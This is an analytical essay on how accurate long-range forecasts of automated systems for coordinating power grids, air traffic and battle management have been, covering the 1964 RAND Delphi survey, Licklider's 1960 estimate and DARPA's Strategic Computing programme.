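# Long-range forecasts of AI systems that coordinate infrastructure and weapons, and how accurate such forecasts have been

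## What is being forecast

A coordinating system is an AI system that allocates and directs many interacting units, such as generators, aircraft, vehicles or weapons, in real time and under shared constraints. People have predicted such systems for most of the history of computing. IFATCA's *Back To The Future*, an article from the international federation of air traffic controllers, traces the hope that computers would take over controllers' critical functions to the late 1950s. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose early work was for the US Air Force, reported a survey in which experts listed breakthroughs they thought urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Governments and armed forces have kept asking when such systems will arrive, because grids, air traffic systems and weapons take a long time to plan and build.

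A forecast is long-range if the predicted event is at least ten years away when the forecast is made. The forecast range is the number of years between the forecast and the date it names. We use "AI" loosely here because many forecasters wrote of computers or automation but meant systems that would do much the same job.

### Three cases

Generators on an alternating-current grid have to produce power at the moment customers use it. If they produce too little, the machines on the network slow down together and the frequency drops below its scheduled value, normally 60 hertz in North America. If they produce too much, it rises. Across most of North America a "balancing authority" looks after each area of the grid, and its control computer works from two measurements: the frequency, and the power flowing over the lines to neighbouring areas. In NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021),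 a reference document from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, engineers combine the two into a single number, the area control error:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

NI_A and NI_S are the actual and scheduled net flow out of the area in megawatts, and F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency in hertz. B is the area's share of the duty to support the frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz (by convention a negative number), and I_ME is a small correction for meter error. In NERC's worked example, an area with B = −50 has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The flow term is −10 MW and the frequency term is +5 MW, so the error is −5 MW. The area should therefore generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high.

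To balance the grid, software signals generators to raise or lower their output. It collects data every two to six seconds, and its corrections work over one to ten minutes. Faster responses don't depend on this software. The inertia of the spinning machines cushions the first seconds, and a governor on each generator reacts within the first minute. Arranging reserves takes from ten minutes to hours. Balancing therefore involves several decisions at different speeds, and the minute-to-minute correction has long been automated. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005) required authorities to run automatic generation control continuously unless doing so harmed reliability, with manual control as the fallback.

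On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identifies no single cause. The first major loss, 355 MW of generation around Granada, came at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The problem was rising voltage, which shunt reactors (coils that absorb the excess) could have eased, but staff switched the reactors by hand. Operators had about 58% of the reactor capacity connected at 12:32 and could not connect the rest in time. Automatic load shedding activated but did not help against overvoltage. The trade publication Digital Substation gives the loss as 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, with supply restored in 16 and 12 hours. heise online's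 *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* puts the number of people affected at around 60 million. The panel dates the fall in frequency to 12:33:19, so a system that monitored only the quantities in the formula above would have detected the problem very late.

Air traffic control uses each aircraft's position, altitude, speed and heading to decide which aircraft should turn, climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, *Section 5. Radar Separation*, generally require aircraft without vertical separation to stay at least 3 nautical miles apart near airports and 5 en route, below about 60,000 feet. The later someone spots a conflict, the faster the decision must be. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, by Erzberger and Heere, describes a design that sorts conflicts by the time left. One program handles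 conflicts about 2 to 30 minutes away. A second, independent program called TSAFE handles those less than two minutes away, and the collision avoidance equipment that large airliners already carry warns pilots about 20 to 35 seconds before a potential collision.

Two minutes is a boundary for a physical reason. An aircraft flying at speed V with bank angle φ turns on a circle of radius

R = V² / (g tan φ)

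where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 450 knots and a 30-degree bank that comes to about 9.5 km, or roughly 5 nautical miles, as wide as the en-route minimum itself. With ten minutes in hand a planner can pretend that aircraft change heading instantly and tidy up afterwards. Close in, the turn is most of the manoeuvre, and a program that ignores it can issue an instruction that fails to clear the conflict.

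Failures of coordination can kill people. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board put much of the blame on a helicopter route that ran directly beneath an approach path. It also found that high workload had reduced the controllers' ability to monitor developing conflicts. The airliner's collision avoidance equipment worked as designed, but its altitude limits kept it from issuing manoeuvre instructions so near the ground. Equipment that used the position broadcasts of other aircraft could have alerted the crew 59 seconds before impact. Better automation might therefore have helped, but it would have been compensating for a badly designed route.

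Battle management means tracking threats and one's own forces, assigning weapons to targets, and revising the assignments as events unfold. Assignment alone is a large problem, because ten weapons that can each engage any of ten targets allow ten billion combinations, and the number changes with every loss or new arrival. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects 81 forecasts that other writers made in the 1990s, most of them for the year 2020. In its "command and control" category, writers predicted that sensors, from satellites to devices on the ground, would feed a single picture of the battlefield that refreshed about every 20 seconds. Commanders would direct attacks by clicking on icons, and weapons hovering over a force would fire in its defence within seconds.

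A grid operator's meters can fail, but in battle management an opponent is also trying to make the measurements wrong. The same collection includes forecasts of attacks that would deceive an enemy's information systems about where forces are, or flood its command posts with information. An error can leave a threat unengaged or kill civilians or friendly troops (one forecaster expected soldiers to carry identification devices for this reason), and a shell can't be recalled once it is fired. Battle management systems also get little practice, because they do their real task only in a war, whereas grid software gets a new reading every few seconds all year.

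### Four events under one name

The committee behind the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting any of several things about a useful machine or process, among them its invention, its performance and the rate at which it spreads. Decades can separate those. For coordinating systems four events need keeping apart:

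1. A laboratory demonstration: the method works in simulation or on a test bench.
2. A qualified system: engineers have built the complete system and it has passed its qualification tests. "Feasible" means this, whether or not anyone uses the result.
3. Use with human approval: the system works on the real network or force, and a person approves each action.
4. Delegated control: the system acts on the real network or force without a person approving each action.

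Engineers commonly rate a technology's maturity on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). At level 1, somebody has observed the basic principle. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory, and at level 7, a prototype works in an operational setting. At level 8, the finished system has been qualified by testing, and at level 9, it has been proven in operation. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as fully true if the technology had reached level 8 by 2020 in any technologically developed country. They also accepted a system that was on sale or in experimental operational use. They did not require level 9 because the chance to prove a weapon in operation depends on politics and war, which they wanted to keep separate from the technology.

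That is a sensible choice for an army deciding what research to fund, but it does not help much in predicting when machines will be in charge. Even reaching level 9 would not show that they are, because the scale measures maturity, not authority. A system that needs a controller's approval for every proposal and a system that acts alone can both be at level 9.

The US attempt to automate air traffic control shows that whether a forecast is true can depend on what exactly it predicts. An invented example is "By 1995, computers will resolve conflicts between aircraft en route." The Federal Aviation Administration had been exploring this idea since the mid-1970s in a programme that became known as Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA). *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control*, a human-factors study of AERA and a rival concept, reports that computers in laboratory simulations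 had already generated conflict-free flight profiles and the clearances to send to pilots. The forecast is therefore true if it refers to a laboratory demonstration.

As a forecast of a qualified system, it is false. AERA's third phase, the fully automated one, was to run on a new computer platform, the Advanced Automation System, which Congress cancelled in 1994. Nelson (2024) maintains in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* that the benefit-cost case was favourable. He worked on that analysis himself, so his verdict is not neutral, but the cancellation stands whatever the merits. Fully automated conflict resolution was still being studied in 2008, when *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels* (Homola, 2008) compared it with manual and interactive resolution at one, two and three times the traffic of the day.

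The last two events can involve the same software. In Erzberger and Heere's concept, a controller may decide, case by case, to assign a detected conflict to TSAFE. If the time to loss of separation falls below a threshold, TSAFE sends its instruction to the aircraft without asking the controller. A pilot must still carry out the instruction, so a person is still involved even then. A forecast that "TSAFE will be in use" could therefore refer to either event.

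Kott and Perconti ran into a related ambiguity. A forecaster may mean a component, a complete system in the hands of its users, or a capability that some unspecified system will provide. "Automated target recognition" could be any of these. Two or three decades later, their assessors had to guess which one the forecaster meant, and they may not all have guessed the same way.

### The forms a forecast takes

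Any dated forecast has, or should have, a curve F(t) behind it, which gives the forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by the end of year t. The curve never falls, and it may level off below 1 because the event may never happen.

Popular writing most often gives a forecast as a single year, which doesn't show the shape of the curve F(t). "2020" might mean the most likely year, the year by which the odds are even, or the year by which the writer would be astonished if the system did not exist. The median date is the year when F(t) reaches 0.5, and the quartiles are the years when it reaches 0.25 and 0.75. A probability by a date, such as "30% by 2040", gives only one point on the curve.

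The word "median" has a different meaning for panels. In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer a survey in rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds and revising their own if they wish. The organisers usually report the middle answer. If seven experts reply 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000, 2020 and "never", the median is 1990, but there is no average because "never" can't be averaged. The quartiles, 1980 and 2020, measure how far the experts disagree with one another, not how unsure each expert is. If all seven had written down 1990 but privately allowed thirty years either way, both quartiles would be 1990 and the panel would look certain.

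A conditional forecast applies only if some condition is met, such as a given level of funding. Converting it to an unconditional forecast requires the probability of the condition and the probability of the outcome if the condition is not met. Suppose a forecaster gives a system an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 with full funding and 10% without, and gives full funding a 50% chance. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the median date is after 2040, despite the 80% figure. Readers who ignore the condition get a much more confident forecast than the one that was made. Kott and Perconti removed such conditions deliberately. Where an author had written that a technology was possible by 2020 given enough progress in some line of research, they assessed the claim that it would be available by 2020. This made the statements easier to check, but sometimes meant testing a claim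 the author had avoided making.

Their exclusions help show what makes a forecast checkable. They left out a well-regarded 1992 assessment of the coming military revolution because it named no target year, and a 2003 briefing because its wording was too broad to judge. They also excluded phrases like "growing role of information" and anything that outsiders could not verify from open literature. A checkable forecast about a coordinating system needs a date and an observable event, and must specify which of the four events it concerns and how much of the network or force it covers. "Computers will control the power grid" doesn't specify which part of the grid it covers, so it was already true of minute-to-minute generation control in North America in 2005 but false of the Spanish shunt reactors in 2025.

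Forecasts stated as probabilities are also hard to check, because no single outcome can refute "30% by 2040". Testing whether such forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, requires a large set of them.

### What goes into a date

A date for delegated control has three parts, which forecasters often leave unstated. Let C be the year in which the methods reach the required capability, at the speed and error rate the job demands. Let S be the year in which the inputs, such as computing power, electricity, materials and money, are available in sufficient supply. Let D be the delay, in years, for building the full system, testing it, and getting permission to let it act. Then, roughly,

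year of delegated control = max(C, S) + D

It is only approximate, because the parts interact. More computing power can bring C forward, and a government that wants the system badly enough can shorten D. A promising demonstration can make funding easier to get, which can move S.

D is the easiest part to forget, and it can be the largest. Kott and Perconti note that a major US defence programme now commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to initial operating capability, and that the underlying science often takes another ten years or more before that. Two forecasters who both write "2050" may therefore disagree widely. One may mean the year the methods are good enough, and the other the year the system runs unsupervised. If both allow twenty years for D, the second expects the methods and inputs to be ready by 2030.

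## Dates from panels of experts

One way to forecast when a machine will be built is to ask a panel of experts and report the median answer. The usual procedure, the Delphi method, originated at RAND in the late 1940s. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, says that hundreds of Delphi studies had been published by then, with examples from the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. This section examines RAND's 1964 survey in detail because its panels gave dates for the tracking of all aircraft, automatic planning and an automated battlefield, and those dates have passed.

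In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) argued that governments already planned fifty years ahead for weapons, cities and schools, and that such plans always rested on somebody's intuition. They thought trend projections were fairly reliable for five to ten years, but that longer forecasts depended increasingly on judgement. They did not claim that experts could see fifty years ahead, but they thought it better to collect judgement carefully from people who knew the subject than to rely on casual guesses.

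### Four rounds of questions

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. More than half were RAND staff (35) or consultants (7). The outsiders who allowed their names to be printed included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor. Engineers were the largest group, with 20 members. Only one respondent was a military officer, although future weapons were one of the six subjects. The other subjects were scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space and the prevention of war.

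Each subject had its own panel, whose members answered four questionnaires about two months apart instead of debating face to face. An average round drew 14 or 15 replies per panel. The aim was to let people learn from each other's reasons without giving an advantage to good speakers or famous names.

On the science panel, for example, the organisers first condensed the members' suggested breakthroughs into 49 items. In the second round, each member spread 100 percentage points over a series of time periods, the last of which were 1997–2013, "later than 2013" and "never". The organisers then worked out roughly when that person's probability reached 50%. Someone who had put 40 points on the years before 1997 and 20 on 1997–2013 would reach it around 2005. Each member's percentages were in effect a crude version of the curve F(t), from which the organisers took the 50% point.

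The panel's date is the median of those points, which was 1975 for reliable weather forecasts. A quarter of the members gave a year before 1972 and a quarter gave one after 1988. Gordon and Helmer judged that 10 of the 49 items, including this one, had a reasonable consensus. They used their own discretion to pick 17 of the other 39 for further questions and dropped the rest. They later regretted giving up on some items so early.

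In the third round members saw where the group stood, and anyone whose date fell well outside the majority's had to give a reason. In the fourth they saw the minority's reasons too. On the chemical correction of hereditary defects, for instance, the minority argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, so somebody would first have to develop a way of growing embryos outside the body. The dates moved as follows, with the quartiles in brackets:

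| Event | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread, socially accepted use of personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | a different question | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

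The panel's median date for personality-control drugs moved 67 years earlier in about four months. Over that time, the organisers had changed the wording from "popular use" of such drugs to a longer description that excluded narcotics and alcohol, and some members had dropped out while others had joined. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the more precise wording had narrowed the range of answers, but they were even less sure what had moved the median.

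The IQ item is closer to this subject, and I think more worrying as a way to produce a date. The organisers first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. By then the panel was dating a much easier event, so its agreement was not about the original one, although Gordon and Helmer present the sequence as an example of what clearer wording can achieve. The easier event then appeared in the study's picture of the year 2000 as "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

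Feedback brought answers closer together. On questions that a panel answered more than once, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. The automation panel converged least, with the gap shrinking to 73% of its original width. Turnover makes the convergence hard to interpret. Only 15% of the automation panel's participants answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one. Gordon and Helmer had no doubt that turnover held convergence back. It could also have increased convergence, if the people who stopped replying were those with unusual views.

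News can also change experts' estimates. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the organisers asked the war panel to estimate the chance of another major war within ten years. None of the members who answered both times raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original value. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to events between the two surveys. An impressive demonstration could similarly shift the estimates of a technology panel that meets just after it.

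### How wide the answers were

The members disagreed more about distant events, and they did so quite regularly. Let x be the number of years from the survey to the median date. On average the gap between the quartiles was also about x, and the median lay a third of the way along it. The typical interval therefore ran from

x − x/3 = 2x/3 to x + 2x/3 = 5x/3

years ahead. An event with a median of 2000 was 36 years away, so its quartiles would fall 24 and 60 years away, in 1988 and 2024. For an event that far off, half the panel would disagree with the median by more than a decade.

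This spread reflects only the differences between people. To measure each person's own uncertainty, the organisers asked three of the panels for a second date, the year by which members were 90% confident that the event would have happened. For events with medians up to 2000, the wait until the 90% year was typically 1.8 times the wait until the 50% year. By this rule, an event with even odds of happening by 1979, fifteen years after the forecast, would have a 90% chance of happening by 1991. That is a confident forecast, because it leaves only one chance in ten that the event would take longer than 27 years or never happen.

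Both rules are averages, and individual items could differ widely from them. For automatic planning, which had a median of 1979, the first rule would give quartiles of 1974 and 1989. The panel's actual quartiles were 1977 and 1997, so even the optimists expected it only shortly before the median, and a substantial minority expected it far later.

### What happened to the dates

The automation panel gave 1974 as the date for "positive and predictive track on all aircraft", with quartiles of 1970 and 1977. This was about right for airliners under radar control in the United States, since computers in the control centres were following them and projecting their positions by the mid-1970s. It was far too early for all aircraft. In March 2014 a Malaysian airliner, flight MH370, disappeared, and years of searching failed to find the main wreck. Tracking is also the easier part of the controller's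 job. The AERA programme had still not automated the work of resolving conflicts between aircraft in real traffic when it lost its computer platform in 1994.

The 1979 date, for "widespread use of automatic decision making at management level for industrial and national planning", is harder to score. Many firms used computers for stock control and production schedules by 1997, the upper-quartile date, and the organisers had told members to count gradual developments as implemented once their effect on society was no longer negligible. On those terms, a lenient judge could count the industrial half as fulfilled, though some years late. The national half failed because ministers and officials still made the decisions, even though governments used computer models of their economies.

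Gordon and Helmer saw military uses for both items. Tracking would let the Air Defense Command follow every aircraft, and automatic decision-making might help direct strategic and tactical combat. They offered these uses as their own extrapolations, for readers to judge, so 1979 is not the panel's date for battle management by computer.

In Gordon and Helmer's study, members of the weapons panel proposed 58 developments, and the majority ruled out all but 32 as infeasible, ineffective or both. Members with access to classified projects had to hold back what they knew, and the others didn't know what was already under way. Gordon and Helmer thought a classified survey would have dated the weapons more reliably. They also asked for separate dates assuming a crash programme, so some of the forecasts are conditional on one.

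One of the 32 items was an "automated tactical capability", with battlefield computers, robot sentries and television surveillance as examples. The study's picture of 1984, compiled from all six panels, includes a "highly automated tactical capability" that is changing ground warfare. Armies had battlefield computers and television cameras by 1984, so the forecast is acceptable for components, but it was decades early for a complete system that runs a battle. Kott and Perconti's collection shows that military writers in the 1990s were still predicting much of this for 2020.

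The same picture includes ground-launched missiles that have become "quite effective" against intercontinental ballistic missiles. The United States switched on a complete system of this kind in North Dakota in 1975, before the forecast date, but shut it down the following year. In 1983 President Reagan called for a research programme to make nuclear missiles obsolete, which suggests that an effective defence was not a year away. The forecast was wrong about how well such a system would work against a large attack.

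On their most natural readings, all four forecasts were too early. But these forecasts are a small, hand-picked group, and the 1964 panels did not always err in that direction. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about six billion. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short RAND retrospective, notes that the population in 2020 was already almost the 8 billion the panel forecast for 2100. The panel had deliberately forecast slower growth than the past trend implied.

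Bauman's assessment of the study as a whole is fairly favorable. She counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translators among the forecasts that came true, and the control of gravity among the obvious failures. But she mostly judges forecasts by whether the thing exists today, not whether it arrived on time. The 1964 forecast was that automatic translating machines would improve world communication by 1984. A reader in 2020 can call that a success, but the date would have misled anyone who relied on it to make plans in 1964.

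*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) finds that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This fits the 1964 automation panel reasonably well, since most of its ideas were sensible things for engineers to work on but its dates were weak.

### An estimate of 1980, and the habit of saying twenty years

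Four years before the RAND survey, J. C. R. Licklider's paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) cited an estimate from a study group on the US Air Force's research problems. The group estimated that artificial intelligence would not enable machines alone to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. Licklider, a psychologist, accepted that machines might one day do most of the thinking alone, but he thought that until then people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. He allowed about five years to develop this partnership, which left about fifteen to use it.

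The estimate could mean that such machines would not arrive before 1980, which was correct and a useful warning to anyone who expected them in the 1960s. It could also mean that they would arrive around 1980, which was much too early. Licklider seems to have read it more or less the second way, since he used the date to work out how many years the partnership would have.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, reread the paper 64 years later. In *Licklider 1960* he says the estimate now "evokes a snicker", and he doubts that it has come true. His impression, he says, is that computers do a lot to improve awareness of the situation but people still make the decisions of military significance. This is partly evidence about what armed forces let machines do, whereas the study group asked what machines would be able to do. Machines might be capable of the problem solving even if generals kept every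 decision for themselves.

Karpathy adds that "20 years away" seems to mean that the forecaster has no idea when something will happen, only that it will take a long time. The 1964 figures give this some support. The automation panel's median dates clustered between 1975 and 1984, and half of them fell within about 20 years of the survey. The space panel also typically looked about 20 years ahead, while the science panel looked about 25 years ahead and the weapons panel only about ten.

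I don't think this proves that the members were guessing. Gordon and Helmer thought the differences between panels were natural given their subjects, and the organisers asked members only for developments they might expect within a certain time. People proposing developments in automation will tend to leave out what is nearly finished and what they can't yet imagine, and the middle of what remains may well be twenty years away. Still, anyone given a date about twenty years away should ask for the reasoning behind it. The date has some content if the forecaster can say which component has to improve and how fast it has been improving, whereas a round number without such reasoning is much closer to what Karpathy describes.

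### Objections to Delphi

Gordon and Helmer listed most of the obvious faults of their survey themselves. They admitted that perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and that some asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually. No member could be equally expert on everything in a panel's field, and volunteers from other panels made the answers less expert still. One respondent said he would prefer one expert's opinion to that of several experts mixed with "a multitude of incompetent guessers". Gordon and Helmer suggested asking people to rate their own competence on each question. Another respondent pointed out that two people who agreed on every point of technology and politics could still give dates at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently.

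They were less worried about the objection that publishing a forecast may change the event. This could happen with weapons, since a government that reads that its rival will probably have automated missile defence by 1984 may start a programme of its own. One panellist thought this made an honest forecast circular, because the probability would depend on what the forecaster announced.

Gordon and Helmer had a neat answer. Let f(x) be the probability that the event will happen if somebody announces that its probability is x. If announcements have no effect, f(x) is the same for every x. If they encourage the event, f rises with x, and if they discourage it, f falls. As long as f changes smoothly, there will be at least one value x₀ for which

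f(x₀) = x₀

and a forecaster who announces x₀ will be right. Suppose, for example, that f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. Announcing 20% would raise the true probability to 30%, so that forecast would refute itself. Announcing 40% would leave it at 40%. The argument shows that an honest forecast is possible. It doesn't show how to find one, since nobody on the panel knows f, and a member who wants the programme to go ahead has a reason to announce something else.

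The most thorough attack came from inside RAND ten years later. Sackman, whose work the Air Force sponsored, examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that the method did not meet professional standards for questionnaires and experiments on people. Delphi organisers chose their experts unsystematically, wrote vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complicated issues. The consensus they reported often resulted from group pressure, because members could see where the majority stood and could avoid being asked for reasons by joining it. He also found considerable evidence that experts and laymen gave indistinguishable answers in many cases.

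If a panel of weapons engineers would predict about the same year as a panel of schoolteachers, the engineers' answer is probably based on something both groups share, such as what they have read in the newspapers. An average of many such answers can look very precise without being based on any technical knowledge.

Sackman wanted governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles, and to hire social scientists trained in questionnaire design instead. I find his criticism of the method more convincing than his proposals. He did not score Delphi's forecasts or compare it with other ways of making long-range forecasts, and he says he has suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results are unreliable. His central demand, that organisers link their questions to outcomes that outsiders can check, is a good one, but a forecast of something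 twenty years away can't be checked for twenty years. A better questionnaire would remove some of the errors described above, but it could not give panel members knowledge that nobody had in 1964.

Gordon and Helmer argued in their defence that planners have to use judgement anyway, and that the same faults are at least as serious when the judgement comes from a committee or a single adviser. This is a fair reply to anyone who would ask a committee instead, but a weaker one to anyone who would do without a date and make a plan that works whether the system arrives in ten years or fifty.

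A panel can also be useful even if its forecasts are inaccurate, because it makes people write down assumptions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Sackman accepts that Delphi may have some value as an informal exercise of this kind. The minority reasons circulated in 1964 are often more interesting than the medians. One objection to an item on the automation list was that legal difficulties and political conservatism would hold it up, which is an argument about the delay D rather than about computers. Another was that automated diagnosis would need constant revision because bacteria and viruses adapt. A planner could have used either objection even if every date on the list was wrong.

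Agreement among experts can also be useful in itself, because departments building parts of one system waste less if they plan for the same year. But they need to know why the experts agree. The 1964 space panel gave remarkably narrow ranges for events in the next fifteen years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to follow. The study's description of 1984 accordingly included a permanent base on the Moon, which has not been built.

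## Dates from government programmes and roadmaps

The 1964 panels had no budget for what they predicted, but a government agency that puts a date on a machine usually has one or is asking for one, so the date is partly a forecast and partly an argument for funding. Planners typically start with a desired capability, break it into parts, and set a deadline for each part by working backwards from the finished system. They also fit the plan to a budget that a legislature might approve.

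The best record of this process concerns Strategic Computing, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 1983. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, reconstruct the process from interviews and internal papers. DARPA commissioned their history and later withdrew its support. They never had full access to the agency's files, but they saw the drafts in which the dates were developed.

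### How the dates got into the plan

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to strengthen the whole field, from chips and faster computers to artificial intelligence, and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would pay only for military products with milestones. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to the agency, rewrite the plan. Cooper was satisfied with her version except that it had no timelines, which she lacked the expertise to supply. Kahn agreed to add them if the plan appeared without an author's name. He then asked experts, most of them already in DARPA's circle of researchers, for ambitious but realistic estimates of where their fields might be in five or ten years with appropriate funding.

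The dates came from a panel of experts, but these experts were answering a different question. Gordon and Helmer had asked for the year by which an event was as likely as not to have happened. Asking where a field might go with enough money invites an answer closer to the earliest plausible year. On the curve F(t), that could easily be the point where the probability is 0.2 rather than 0.5. Many of the experts could also expect to receive some of the money.

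A July 1983 draft of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman observe that breakthroughs cannot be foreseen, so the managers of the military projects had little to base their designs on. The published plan (1983) says more mildly that its timelines chart what might become possible and are not a closed schedule for building a specific machine. Researchers could read the plan as a research programme while Congress read it as a timetable.

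The plan had one application for each service: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy. An earlier draft had an underwater vehicle instead of the land vehicle, and the published plan left open the possibility of switching back. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits much of the selection to Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager who looked for applications that the research would probably support and that would intrigue the services.

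Planners worked backwards from what they wanted the vehicle to do. It was supposed to cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, choose its own route, identify targets and report what it found. A university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing to move one metre down a corridor. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h covers nearly 17 metres a second, so the same calculation would have to run about 15,000 times faster, and open country is much harder to interpret than a corridor.

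DARPA's planners estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could run 30 to 40 million. Elsewhere in the same plan they put the long-range requirement at a trillion operations a second, a difference that could shift a date by years. The computer also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

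The milestones leading up to the goal were two years apart. The vision system was to recognise crude objects in simple terrain by fiscal 1986, match landmarks to a map by 1988, handle obstacles in complex terrain by 1990, and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992. The even spacing suggests that the dates came more from a planning calendar than from estimates of how hard each step was.

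DARPA calculated the budget from the top down. It estimated from experience with technologies such as time-sharing and computer networks that each new technology needed a community of at least 100 professionals for eight to ten years. The plan called for about ten such communities for the technology and another five to ten for the applications, at a peak cost of nearly $150 million a year. This calculation is the closest the plan comes to giving evidence for its ten-year length, because it draws on how long earlier technologies had taken.

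The plan budgeted $50 million, $95 million and $150 million for the first three years, and left the next two "to be determined". It put the five-year total at $600 million in the summary but $500 million in a later chapter. The larger figure is about right if spending stayed at $150 million a year. The 1992 milestones depended on funding that DARPA had not yet specified.

### What a billion dollars bought

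According to figures DARPA released to Roland, the programme spent $1,000,417,775.68 over eleven years. The precision is a little misleading because secret money also passed in and out of the budget, though a former DARPA manager thought the amounts roughly cancelled out.

The vehicle passed its early tests. Late in 1984 DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one planned, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings. The vehicle had to follow a kilometre of paved road, and the rules allowed it to drive without visual control for up to a quarter of the time. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h, with 870 metres under visual control. In November 1985 it passed a harder test with a sharp curve, a junction and a return trip, at speeds of up to 10 km/h.

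Neither test gave much evidence about whether the vehicle could cross open country at 60 km/h. The schedule left Martin Marietta, the company building the vehicle, no time for experimental technology, so it mostly bought existing components. The university groups that were supposed to supply better vision software did not receive their contracts until 1985, and three other contractors did not receive theirs until 1986. The engineers also found that every change of conditions caused some failure. In autumn, the low sun glittered off pebbles in the road surface, and the vehicle lost the edge of the road. Shadows and fresh patches of asphalt also caused errors. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but failed on curves, and a third handled curves but was too slow on the onboard computers.

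DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) treats the project as the next major advance in outdoor autonomous driving after the research robots of the 1970s. But Roland and Shiman wrote in 2002 that its successors at Carnegie Mellon University did not do what the 1983 plan had promised. The nearest equivalent came in October 2005, about twelve years late, when a Stanford University car drove about 212 km of desert tracks in just under seven hours in a race that DARPA organised. Its task was easier than the one in the plan, because the organisers supplied the route as a list of satellite-navigation points and the car did not have to look for targets.

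The pilot's associate was supposed to monitor the aircraft, understand speech in a noisy cockpit and advise on tactics. It produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it as well.

Battle management did better. Roland and Shiman count it as a success because it gave the Navy two expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) for planning and analysis. The Navy used them, but they did considerably less than the system in the plan. That system would have used about 20,000 rules to infer what an enemy intended, propose responses, simulate each one and write the operation plan once the commander had chosen. Even the full system would have left the choice to the commander, so the plan never set a date for delegated control at sea.

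Strategic Computing's most celebrated product, a logistics program called DART that planned the loading of transport, was not in the 1983 plan and was added later. DART is said to have contributed enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on artificial intelligence. Roland and Shiman report this as something people say and give no calculation. If the claim is even roughly right, the programme was a better investment than its record on dates suggests.

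By the late 1980s DARPA's managers saw that the main goals were out of reach. They shifted the emphasis to fast computers for numerical work and let the original programme fade from view, while funding continued under the old heading. Congressional auditors noticed this in 1993, but Congress did not ask for an accounting. An agency can therefore miss a date without announcing it.

The programme's forecasts were far too early, but both its supporters and its opponents took them seriously. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed by researchers worried about nuclear war, campaigned against the "killer robots" it expected the programme to produce.

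### Software for a battle that had never happened

A defence against nuclear missiles would leave a commander very little time to decide. DARPA said in its 1983 plan that such a defence would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which followed President Reagan's speech of March 1983, would therefore have needed to delegate control to machines as soon as it began operating. Reagan set no deadline and said the task might not be finished before the end of the century. The United States spent about $30 billion on the initiative over the next ten years.

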